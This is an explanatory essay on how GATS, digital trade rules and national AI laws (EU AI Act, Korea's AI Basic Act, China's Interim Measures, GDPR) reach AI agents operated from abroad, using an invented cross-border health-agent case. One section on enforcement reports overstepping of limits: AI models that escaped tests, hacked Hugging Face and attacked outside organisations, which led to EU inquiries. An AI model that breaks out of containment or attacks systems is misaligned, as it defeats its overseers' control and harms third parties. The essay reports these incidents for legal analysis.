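# Services trade law and the regulation of AI agents operated from abroad

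## An AI agent across a border and the rules of services trade

Services trade law is the body of international rules on how governments may treat services that foreign suppliers sell to their residents. Its main text is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty in force since January 1995, which covers almost all services, including banking, transport, software and medicine. Many governments have since added digital trade agreements, which are treaties or treaty chapters on matters such as data flows and source code. GATS and these agreements now bear on AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions for a user, such as booking, paying or filing. A company can run an agent in one country for users in many others, and each of those countries may want to license, test, restrict or ban it. Any such rule also affects trade in a service, so the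 company's home government can complain that it breaks a trade promise.

Take an invented case. A company in Country A runs a health agent. A user in Country B photographs a mole on her arm and uploads the picture. The agent reads the photo, advises her to see a dermatologist within two weeks, finds a clinic near her with a free slot on Thursday, books it and pays the deposit from her card. The company has no office, staff or servers in Country B. Country B has five rules:

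1. No health agent may act without human approval.
2. Nobody may supply health advice without a licence, and an agent must pass a test before release.
3. The supplier must keep a representative in Country B.
4. Health records must stay in Country B.
5. The regulator may inspect an agent's code and its model weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves).

None of the five rules refers to nationality. Still, a company based in Country B already has an address there and probably stores its records there, while the company in Country A would have to hire a representative, rent storage and split its database. The approval rule also changes the product itself. If a nurse has to confirm each booking, the company needs nurses, and running the agent for one more user is no longer nearly free.

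### Who may regulate the agent

Before trade law becomes relevant, Country B needs jurisdiction over a company outside its territory. Ryngaert (2014), in *Jurisdiction*, defines this as the legal authority of states to set and enforce rules about acts inside or outside their territory, and distinguishes three forms.

Prescriptive jurisdiction is the authority to make rules. Few international lawyers doubt that a state may extend its laws beyond its borders in many circumstances, according to *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, a 2024 article in the *American Journal of International Law*. The article quotes an influential American restatement of the law, which requires a "genuine connection" between the state and the thing it regulates. Country B has one, since the patient, the clinic and any harm are all there. The EU relies on a similar link in its AI Act, which reaches some providers outside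 the Union. But Country A also has a genuine connection, through the company and its servers, and international law has no settled way to rank the two. Ryngaert wrote in a later chapter that most jurisdictional conflicts between states, like this one, concern how far a state's regulatory laws reach.

Adjudicatory jurisdiction is the authority of courts to hear a case. If the agent tells the user that a melanoma is harmless, she may want to sue at home, and a court in Country B would then have to decide whether it can hear a claim against a foreign company.

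Enforcement jurisdiction is the authority to make people comply, and it generally stops at the border. Country B's inspectors cannot enter a data centre in Country A and copy the model weights unless Country A consents. They can act on what is within reach by ordering app stores to drop the agent, payment companies to refuse its charges, and clinics to refuse its bookings. Much of the representative rule's appeal is that it gives the regulator somebody within reach to summon and fine.

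On the usual account, GATS does not settle which of the two countries should regulate the agent, but leaves Country B's authority where it was and limits how Country B may use it. Trachtman (2015), in *Regulatory Jurisdiction and the WTO*, accepts that the WTO is not explicitly concerned with regulatory jurisdiction over prudential rules, but argues that several devices in its law allocate it implicitly. One of Trachtman's examples is the *Gambling* dispute, over US laws against betting services that operators in Antigua supplied online. WTO law would have this effect in the health case if Country B lost a dispute over its test and dropped it, because the only tests left would be Country A's, if it had any.

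This allocation is harder for services than for goods, a difficulty the legal scholar Alexia Herwig traces to the process-based nature of many services. A customs officer can check a thermometer when it arrives, but the quality of a skin check depends largely on how the company trained the model, what it tested and who reviews the mistakes, and all of that work happens in Country A. A regulator in Country B who cares about quality will therefore end up writing rules about conduct abroad.

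### What counts as trade in services

Article I of the *General Agreement on Trade in Services* applies the treaty to "measures by Members affecting trade in services", and both parts of that phrase are broad. The WTO Secretariat's introduction, *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2022), lists laws, regulations, procedures and single administrative decisions as measures, whether they come from a national government, a province, a city or a private body using delegated powers. If Country B delegates the testing of health agents to its medical association, a refusal by the association is still Country B's measure. The treaty excludes most air traffic rights. It also excludes services, such as policing, that a government supplies neither commercially nor in competition with anyone, but neither exclusion covers a paid skin-check app.

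GATS then sorts trade into four modes of supply, according to where the supplier and the consumer are at the time of the transaction. In mode 1, cross-border supply, both stay in their own countries and the service crosses the border. The Secretariat's examples include tele-medical advice, so the health agent fits well. In mode 2, consumption abroad, the consumer travels, as when a resident of Country B uses the agent while on holiday in Country A. In mode 3, commercial presence, the company opens a subsidiary in Country B and serves users through it. Mode 4 is the presence of natural persons, for example when the company sends a dermatologist to Country B for three months to review the agent's advice.

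The legal position may differ among the four even if the photo and the advice are identical, because governments make their commitments mode by mode. A country can open mode 3 fully while promising nothing in mode 1. The representative rule also pushes a mode 1 supplier part of the way towards mode 3.

Trade over computer networks, which corresponds roughly to mode 1, is now more than half of recorded services trade. The WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026) puts exports of digitally delivered services at US$5.26 trillion in 2025, up 10% in a year. They made up 15.2% of all exports of goods and services, and about 55% of the US$9.56 trillion in commercial services exports. They have grown more than fivefold since 2005, 冯 (2026) reported in *WTO报告推演三种未来情景* from the launch of this year's *World Trade Report*. For services trade as a whole, the WTO forecast in March that volume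 would grow by 4.8% in 2026, but by October it had cut this to 3.3% because war in the Middle East disrupted transport and travel, according to 焦 (2026) in *世贸组织上调2026年全球货物贸易增长预期*, written for the Xinhua news agency. Digitally delivered services depend less on the business cycle than transport and travel do.

Nobody counts exports of AI agents separately. The closest figure is an experimental estimate in the March outlook that the EU exported about US$525 billion of "AI-enabled" services in 2024, up from US$230 billion in 2022, in the four broad sectors where the data matched. WTO statisticians combined business surveys on AI use with export records to produce it. A consulting firm that drafts its reports with a chatbot can therefore count, so the figure measures how widely exporters use AI and is a poor guide to sales of agents to foreign users. Only simulations are available for future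 years. In an optimistic scenario in the WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), where all regions adopt AI, cumulative growth in digitally delivered services by 2040 is nearly 18 percentage points higher than in the baseline.

### Duties a country always has, and duties it chooses

Some GATS duties bind every member in almost every sector. The main one is most-favoured-nation treatment (MFN), which requires Country B to treat services and suppliers from Country A no less favourably than like ones from any other country. It cannot admit health agents from Country C while restricting like agents from Country A. Members could list exemptions when they joined, and more than 90 still have some, but according to the WTO introduction these mostly concern road transport and audio-visual services. Countries may also favour each other in a trade agreement that has substantial sectoral coverage,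 and a member may recognise licences or certificates from one country if it gives others a fair chance to show that theirs deserve the same. So if Country B accepted safety tests from Country C, Country A could ask for that chance. Country B must also publish its rules promptly and give foreign suppliers access to a tribunal or procedure that can review administrative decisions.

Other duties bind a country only if it has accepted them in its schedule of commitments. The two most important are market access and national treatment. Market access is a promise not to limit the number of suppliers, the value of transactions or assets, the number of operations or quantity of output, the number of people employed, the legal form of the supplier, or the share of foreign capital. National treatment is a promise to treat foreign services and suppliers no less favourably than like domestic ones. The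 test is whether foreigners get equal opportunities to compete, so a rule worded identically for everyone can still breach it. None of Country B's five rules sets a number or a quota, so Country A would have to base any complaint on their effects.

In goods trade, national treatment covers every product that has crossed the border. Governments could accept that because they could still limit imports with tariffs. Services have no customs line at which to charge a tariff, so a universal duty of national treatment would have come close to free entry, and hardly any government was ready for that.

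A country that schedules a sector can still regulate it. The preamble to GATS recognises the right to regulate and to introduce new regulations, and according to the Secretariat's introduction, members need not list qualification requirements for teachers or compulsory insurance for doctors in their schedules. Lighter duties apply to licensing rules in scheduled sectors. A country must administer them reasonably, objectively and impartially, and tell applicants the outcome within a reasonable time. GATS also limits burdensome requirements that nobody could have expected when the country made its commitment.

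It is disputed whether that leaves suppliers of AI services enough protection. In *How a new generation of trade barriers is reshaping global services*, written for the World Economic Forum, Li and Stephenson argue that differences between national AI rules can act as a market access barrier even where no country has an explicit restriction. Their example is an insurance underwriting tool that its maker has to redesign for each market because liability rules and risk classes differ. They don't measure the cost of this, but the mechanism is plausible. In the health case, five countries with five different pre-release tests could keep out a small company that could pass any one of them.

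### How to read a line of a schedule

The schedules are part of the treaty. When governments signed the results of the negotiations on 15 April 1994, there were 95 schedules and 61 lists of MFN exemptions, according to the *Guide to Reading the GATS Schedules of Specific Commitments* (1997). Members usually organise their schedules by a WTO classification of 12 broad sectors and some 160 sub-sectors. Health-related services and computer services are classified separately, which will matter for an agent that arguably provides both.

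A schedule has at least eight entries for each sub-sector, covering market access and national treatment in each of the four modes. Most entries are either "None" or "Unbound". "None" means no limitations, and so a full commitment. "Unbound" means no commitment, so the country remains free to impose any limit of that type. A country can also make a partial commitment by listing the specific limits it wants to keep.

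The WTO introduction includes a sample schedule for an imaginary member called Arcadia. Its line for retailing services comes to this:

| Mode of supply | Limits on market access | Limits on national treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Cross-border | Unbound, except mail order: none | Unbound, except mail order: none |
| 2. Consumption abroad | None | None |
| 3. Commercial presence | Foreigners may hold at most 51% of the equity | Only companies under Arcadian control can get investment grants |
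| 4. Presence of natural persons | Unbound, apart from the entries for all sectors | Unbound |

Arcadia may not stop its residents from shopping abroad, but it may stop a foreign chain from owning more than 51% of a local shop. It has promised not to restrict mail-order sales across the border, and has made no promises about other cross-border sales. It is unclear whether "mail order" covers a website or an AI agent that shops on its own, since most schedules date from the 1990s and their drafters did not have to consider the question. The "entries for all sectors", which lawyers call horizontal commitments, are in a separate part at the start of the schedule. Arcadia's entries admit some senior executives and specialists transferring within their company, and sales negotiators for up to 90 days.

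For the health agent, if Country B's entry for the relevant sub-sector is "none" under mode 1 in both columns, Country B has promised not to impose any of the listed market access limits and not to disadvantage the company in Country A against local rivals. If the entries are "unbound", it can do both, and Country A can rely only on MFN and the other general duties. A schedule sets only a minimum, so Country B may be far more open in practice than its schedule requires, and may later tighten its rules to the scheduled level. It can also withdraw a commitment that has been in effect for three years, if it gives three months' notice and negotiates compensation for the members affected, normally better access elsewhere.

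### From promise to dispute

A rule that breaches a country's trade commitments may still be lawful. The general exceptions in GATS Article XIV allow measures necessary for aims such as protecting public morals, health or privacy, as long as the country does not use them for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Article XIV bis covers essential security interests. Country B would rely on the health exception for most of its five rules.

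The company cannot bring a WTO case itself, so the government of Country A would have to do it. That government would first request consultations with Country B and, if those failed, ask for a panel, normally of three people, to rule on the complaint. Either government could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal with seven seats that lost its quorum in December 2019.

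A panel would take the questions in a fairly settled order. It would first ask what the agent supplies, from where, and who the supplier is, because the answers determine which line of Country B's schedule to read. It would then ask what Country B promised on that line and whether the rule breaks the promise, and Country A would have to prove the breach. At this stage, the panel would examine the approval and representative rules as possible bans, limits or unequal treatment, and the licence and test as domestic regulation. Country B would have to show that an exception applies only if the panel found a breach. The records and inspection rules need a further check, because newer digital trade agreements deal directly with data and source code and may bind Country B where its GATS schedule does not. If Country A wins, it still has to find a way to make Country B comply.

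## How national AI laws reach systems operated from abroad

Country B's rules are invented, but most have counterparts in real law. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, Korea requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, and China requires security assessments and algorithm filings for many chatbots open to its public. Each law also has a clause that sets out whom it binds, which determines whether a company with no office in the country has duties there.

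### Who falls under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*) applies to companies outside the Union in two main ways, both set out in *Article 2*.

First, the Act binds every provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name, even free of charge. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. If Country B were an EU member, the company in Country A would be a provider from the day it made the health agent available there. The woman with the mole would have no duties under the Act, because it exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

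The second route is through the system's output. The Act binds providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Suppose a hospital in Country A runs the health agent for its own patients, and a clinic in Lyon starts sending it photographs for a second opinion. The hospital has never offered an AI system to anyone in Europe, but the clinic uses the agent's reports in France, so the hospital has duties as a deployer. Without this route, EU companies could avoid the Act by sending the work abroad.

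The reach of the output route is unclear. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024), a law firm's analysis in the journal *Data Protection Ireland*, points out that the article covers output that is "used" in the EU, while the recital explaining it covers output that is "intended to be used" there. The difference matters if a patient in Country A gets a report at home, flies to Spain and shows it to a doctor. The company could then owe duties under EU law on the article's wording, but would owe none on the recital's. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but don't let a recital override one. I expect a court to read some requirement of intention into the article, since the literal reading would cover almost every AI company in the world, but a cautious company can't rely on that.

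Article 2 also excludes from the Act systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems built solely for scientific research. It excludes open-source systems too, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules.

### What the Act requires, and when

The duties take effect in stages. The European Union changed the timetable in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

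| Rules | Apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" systems and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems, by type of use | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

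The prohibitions apply to foreign and European suppliers alike. The original list includes systems that manipulate people into significant harm, social scoring, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The new ban covers "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into realistic nude or sexual images without their consent. It applies to providers that intend their system to make such images. It also applies if the system's design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, without major technical modification, and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. The recitals list possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. People and organisations that use a system break the ban only if they use it to make such images.

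A company abroad that sells a general image generator to Europeans must therefore build in protections, even if it never intended the product to make nude images. The ban does not cover other uses, such as cartoons, images made with the person's explicit consent, and medical simulations. This makes it much narrower than a ban on image generators, and that would matter if a government challenged it under GATS.

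Some high-risk systems serve a listed use, such as hiring or access to essential services. The European Commission's Q&A page *Scope and objectives* gives the example of a system that assesses whether someone can receive a certain medical treatment. Other high-risk systems are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside check under existing EU product laws, including the laws on lifts, toys and medical devices. The health agent probably belongs in this second group, because EU law treats most software that helps diagnose disease as a medical device needing an outside certifier. Its AI Act duties would then start in August 2028, though the medical device rules already apply to it.

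In *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, Sekine, a professor of international economic law, lists the requirements for both types, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. The oversight duty is looser than Country B's approval rule. Under Article 14 of the Act, a person must be able to follow what the system is doing, override it and stop it, but nobody has to confirm each booking. Sekine writes that the quality management system providers must run could be an onerous barrier to entry for foreign suppliers.

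The EU postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and because companies faced a heavier burden than lawmakers had expected. Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from most of the duties until their design changes significantly. That exemption may not last long for an agent whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months.

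Providers outside the EU also have to appoint an authorised representative inside it. Article 54 requires this for general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, and Article 22 for high-risk systems. The representative holds a written mandate, keeps the technical documents available for ten years and deals with the authorities. It can be a law firm or a specialist agency, so the provider does not have to open an office, though even this lighter duty raises a question under GATS. The EU has postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 22, so the health agent's maker would not need an AI Act representative until 2028, unless it also sold its own general-purpose model.

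### The Commission's powers and its first cases

The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks their models pose to society. Most leading Western companies, but not Meta, signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

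The 2024 Act already let the AI Office supervise AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, including many of the agents sold by companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. The July amendment gave the Office sole charge of these systems and added those whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. It excludes systems related to regulated products, so national authorities still supervise a health agent that counts as a medical device. The Office can order a company to provide access to the systems it supervises and explain how they work. It can also enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms, but only in the Union. If a company has no premises there, the Office has to rely on orders and daily penalty payments.

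The first cases concern agents that escaped from tests. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was in talks with both companies by the end of that month. Both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of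 how people use the models.

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to people Bloomberg quoted on 4 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, also reports that the European Commission says it has only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

The companies' best defence is the research exemption. Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release, and both incidents happened during tests, so several lawyers think the Act does not cover them. But under the same paragraph, the Act still covers testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, found it unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

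The lawyers seem to be right about the words "real-world testing". The Act defines it as testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, in order to gather data, and nobody at either company planned the break-ins for that purpose. The Commission has a stronger argument under Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That duty would require much less if the exemption covered everything before release. This reading fits what people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's case would be stronger still if the models were already on sale in Europe when the tests took place, because the exemption covers only activity before release.

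The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. Harm to a European organisation would give the EU a direct interest in tests that American companies ran. Enforcement is also politically risky. The Next Web reported that the US president threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

### Korea, China and the EU's data protection law

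Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 4 extends it to acts abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea. This wording is broader than the EU's market route, because it can cover a company that has offered nothing in Korea. Most of the Act's duties concern either transparency, such as telling users that they are dealing with generative AI, or "high-impact" AI, a category that includes medical devices.

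Article 36 requires some foreign companies with no address or place of business in Korea to appoint a domestic representative, who submits safety documents and answers to the ministry. The law treats the representative's breaches of these duties as the company's own. Only large suppliers have to appoint one. The implementing decree sets three alternative thresholds:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year (roughly US$700 million)
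- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won
- an average of at least one million users a day in Korea

A start-up running the health agent from Country A would fall below all three thresholds, whereas the EU's representative duty has no exemption for small companies. Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. A large company could easily afford to ignore a fine of that size, so the representative probably matters more to the ministry than the fine.

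China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been in force since 15 August 2023. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment, and its provider must file its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators have applied that description widely to public chatbots, but it less obviously fits an agent that only looks at moles and books appointments.

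Article 20 of the Interim Measures has the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, notify the relevant bodies to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" against non-compliant services from abroad, which in practice means blocking them. The Measures have no equivalent of the Korean representative. Under Article 23, providers must obtain any licence that other laws require, and foreign investors must follow China's investment rules.

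The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, uses a third test. Article 3 covers a company outside the EU that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Article 27 generally requires such a company to appoint a representative in the EU. The health agent would need one under this rule well before 2028, because it processes medical photographs of people in the EU on a large scale. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, list overlapping laws among the main problems for companies, because a single AI decision can break several at once and lead to several penalties.

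| Law | Foreign suppliers covered | Local representative | Main sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Those that sell into the EU market, or whose system's output is used there | Yes, for general-purpose models now and high-risk systems later | Fines of up to 7% of turnover for prohibited practices and 3% for most other breaches; withdrawal from the market |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Those whose acts affect the Korean market or users | Yes, above the size thresholds | Fines of up to 30 million won; corrective orders |
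| China's Interim Measures | Those that serve the public in mainland China | No | Blocking |
| GDPR | Those that offer goods or services to people in the EU, or monitor them | Yes, with some exceptions | Fines of up to 4% of turnover; orders to stop processing data |

### Effects, targeting and the charge of overreach

These laws rest partly on the effects principle, which is much older than AI and allows a state to regulate conduct abroad that has consequences on its territory. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice allowed Turkey to prosecute a French officer over a collision on the high seas because Turkish sailors had died on a Turkish ship. American courts then applied the principle to foreign cartels. In its 2017 *Intel* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice accepted it for competition law, provided that the effects in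 the EU are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. Korea's Article 4 is also an effects rule, but its text does not include those three conditions.

Targeting is narrower and requires the supplier to have directed its business at the country. In the 2010 consumer contract cases *Pammer* and *Hotel Alpenhof*, the Court of Justice held that a website does not target a country merely because people there can open it. The Court told judges to look for signs such as the language, the currency or a telephone number with an international code. The GDPR's recitals take a similar approach, and China's rule is close to it.

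AI agents make language and currency less useful as signs that a provider is targeting a country. A general agent answers in whatever language the user writes in and can pay in most currencies, so its maker may target no particular country and still have customers in 150. But an agent that acts leaves stronger evidence than a website does. When the health agent finds a clinic ten minutes from the user's home, books a slot and pays a deposit there, its maker can hardly claim not to have known it was serving someone in Country B.

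Few people object to a state regulating what its residents buy, but critics see overreach when its rules also govern how a product was made abroad. Bassini (2025), in *Regulate to Compete?*, describes the AI Act as reflecting a "universal regulatory ambition" and gives copyright as an example. Providers of general-purpose models must respect the choice of European rights holders to keep their works out of training data, even if all the training happened elsewhere and EU copyright law would not normally apply to it. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, written with research support from Meta and Google, asks whether a company that trains a model abroad in full compliance with local law can release it in Europe if that law differs from the EU's.

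The EU can reasonably answer that every product rule affects foreign factories. A toy maker in Country A has to use paint that meets European rules if it wants to sell toys in Europe, and nobody calls that a violation of Country A's sovereignty. This answer works well for a safety test on the health agent, since a model that misses melanomas in Country A will also miss them in Country B. It works less well for copyright, because training a model on a novel without permission makes it no more dangerous to its European users, and the rule in effect sets conditions on copying that took place lawfully in another country. The EU can say that without the rule its own developers would be at a disadvantage, but that is an argument about competition, and a trade tribunal might be less sympathetic to it.

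The complaint also depends on how much these laws change products elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports two opposing views in the literature. The first is that the Act has little effect outside Europe, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and cheaply write extra documents for European customers. The second is that the European standard becomes the global one for companies that signed the EU's code of practice, because the code's safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate version for each market costs too much. The first view seems right for most high-risk duties, which largely require paperwork and controls around the system. The second is more convincing for measures such as refusal training, which changes the model's weights.

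### Enforcing the law against an absent company

A fine is a weak tool against a company with no assets in the country. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet. The French data protection authority fined it €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million the next year for ignoring its order. In September 2024 the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no place of business and no customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. It had a point about collection, because courts generally refuse to collect another state's fines. Most US states have adopted a model law on foreign money judgments that expressly excludes fines and penalties. The Dutch authority responded by looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

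OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and many paying customers in Europe. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web, "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach", and added that refusing an information request is itself grounds for a fine. Legally, this applies to any provider, but in practice it applies mainly to companies that want to keep their European business. When Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, OpenAI had no office in the EU. It still blocked ChatGPT in Italy, made changes and restored access about four weeks later.

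App stores give a regulator more leverage over companies that don't cooperate, because Apple and Google have assets almost everywhere. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator asked the Chinese company DeepSeek how its chatbot handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from the Italian stores, and the regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek cooperated more with Korea's privacy regulator. In February 2025 it appointed a representative there, admitted that it had neglected parts of Korean privacy law and suspended new downloads until April. Removing an app stops most new users, but people who already have it can keep using it, and the website may stay open.

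A government can partly enforce its AI law against a foreign provider by blocking the provider's website. China does this routinely. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office and national authorities have the powers in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. They can require internet companies to restrict access to a website, but only where a product poses a serious risk and no other effective means exist. Users can get around a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. Blocking also doesn't stop people from using a model whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes its weights, so a company in Milan can run the model on its own servers without any contact with China.

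Most governments regulate AI operated from abroad by putting pressure on its local users, who are within their reach. Schwab and colleagues looked at rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, and found that only 22% of the provisions were binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions imposed a binding duty on a model developer to evaluate its model. The duties that did exist fell on deployers, purchasers, platforms and firms that a regulator already supervised for other reasons. These governments can regulate a bank or hospital that uses a foreign model, even though they cannot license or tax the model's developer.

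Country B could use the same approach by telling its clinics to accept bookings only from agents whose makers have appointed a representative. Clinics would probably obey because they need their licences, and the company in Country A would have to appoint a representative or lose the booking feature. The order would do little about the advice itself. If a version of the agent only looked at the photograph and said the mole seemed harmless, it would not need access to clinics, and the regulator would again have to rely on app stores and blocking.

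## What service an AI agent supplies, from where, and who supplies it

If Country B told its clinics to refuse the health agent's bookings and Country A complained, a panel would first need to find the right line of Country B's schedule. Suppose that Country B wrote its schedule in 1994 and that three lines matter, each with the same entry for market access and national treatment:

| Sub-sector | Mode 1 (across the border) | Mode 2 (consumer abroad) | Mode 3 (local establishment) |
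| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data processing | None | None | None |
| Medical services | Unbound | None | None |
| Payment services | Unbound | None | None |

If the company sells data processing across the border, Country B has promised it full access, because "none" in its schedule means no limits. If it sells medical services, Country B has promised it nothing unless a panel finds that the user consumes the service abroad or that the company has an establishment in Country B.

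### Goods or services

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO treaty on goods, requires national treatment for every imported product and prohibits most quotas. If the agent were a good, those duties would bind Country B regardless of its services schedule. GATS has no definition of a service that could settle whether the agent is a good or a service. As Zhang (2015) points out in *Covered or Not Covered*, GATS defines only *trade* in services, through the four modes.

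The health agent is easy to classify because nothing tangible crosses the border and the company keeps the model on its own servers. A handheld skin scanner with the model built in would be harder. In *China–Audiovisual Products*, the Appellate Body applied China's promises on goods trade to its rules on imported films, even though the physical reel may not be the "essential feature" of how a distributor exploits a film. Roessler's *Appellate Body Ruling in China–Publications and Audiovisual Products* discusses commentators who ask whether the Appellate Body will now treat anything tangible as a good, even a paper lottery ticket. On that approach the scanner would fall under GATT, while a monthly subscription for its skin reports could still be a service.

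*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, calls a general classification of generative AI as goods "legally and strategically untenable" and analyses national AI rules under GATS and the WTO's treaty on intellectual property. It describes classification as a strategic choice because it determines which duties a government has to respect. The case against classification as goods is convincing for an agent that runs on its maker's servers, where the customer never possesses anything. It is less obvious for a file of model weights that a hospital buys once and runs on its own machines, much as it would use software from a disc. WTO members have never agreed whether a downloaded program is a good or a service.

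### The 1991 classification

Almost every member based its schedule on a list of sectors that the GATT Secretariat circulated in July 1991, which trade lawyers call W/120 after its document number. Most of the list's sub-sectors carry a code from the provisional Central Product Classification (CPC), a United Nations statistical system of the same year, and the CPC's notes describe what each code covers. Members did not have to use either text, and some left the codes out.

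Division 84 of the CPC covers computer and related services, including data processing (843) and databases (844). Group 931 covers human health services, including general (93121) and specialised (93122) medical services. An agent that examines moles could be classified under both. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on AI and trade law, Soprana (2022) attributes part of the uncertainty over GATS to this mixture of cognitive abilities and computer programs.

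The Secretariat's reasons for choosing the CPC favour classifying AI diagnosis as a medical service. It preferred a system that sorts trade by output to those that sort by the seller's activity, so a post office that lends money supplies a financial service. Zhang suggests that a service's intended end-use is the best guide to its nature, and lists telediagnosis among the activities for which information technology mostly provides a new means of delivery. A user who uploads a photograph of a mole wants an opinion on it, and the company uses computing to produce that opinion.

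W/120 is not entirely consistent. One of its categories, "services provided by midwives, nurses, physiotherapists and para-medical personnel", describes the supplier. If Country B had made a commitment only on that line, it could argue that a model belongs to none of those professions, even if the agent does exactly what a triage nurse does. Data processing appears under both computer services and telecommunications, with the same code, and some members made different commitments in the two places. This is hard to reconcile with the Appellate Body's holding in *Gambling* that a service cannot fall within two sectors of the same schedule.

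The CPC has its own rules for services that seem to fit more than one category, to be applied in this order:

1. Prefer the category with the most specific description.
2. Classify a composite service by the component that gives it its essential character.
3. If neither rule decides the matter, choose the category that comes last in numerical order.
4. If no category fits, choose the one to which the service is most akin.

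The first three rules all favour classifying the skin check as a medical service. "Specialised medical services" describes it more specifically than "data processing" does, the advice gives the product its essential character, and the code for specialised medical services (93122) comes after the code for data processing (843).

These rules don't bind a panel. The CPC's drafters wrote them for statisticians, and the Appellate Body treats W/120 itself as only a supplementary aid to interpretation. A panel reads a schedule like any other treaty text, starting from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The CPC matters much more if the schedule cites its codes.

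### "Dr. AI"

The legal scholar Anupam Chander gives an example close to the health agent. In "Dr. AI", a country prohibits unlicensed medical diagnosis and has no procedure for licensing an AI, so it interprets the prohibition as covering all AI diagnosis. A foreign company with a smartphone app that assesses skin lesions wants to challenge this. The country has made no commitment on medical services but a full one on data processing, a sector that at least 77 countries have opened to some degree.

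Chander concludes that the company could probably not rely on the data processing commitment. The "most specific" rule puts the app under medical services, so the commitment would protect the company only as a seller of data processing, which the country has not banned. In the invented schedule above, Country B would be in the same position and could restrict the agent's advice, subject only to MFN and its other general duties.

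Suppose a country has opened medical services but not data processing. Chander argues that the medical commitment has to include the computing that goes into a diagnosis, because otherwise the country could require foreign diagnostic companies to use domestic AI. The WTO's *Guidelines for the Scheduling of Specific Commitments*, which members adopted in 2001, seem to contradict this, because they provide that a commitment gives no right to supply uncommitted services that are inputs to the committed one. Zhang's example is that a full commitment on online content does not entitle a company to sell internet access.

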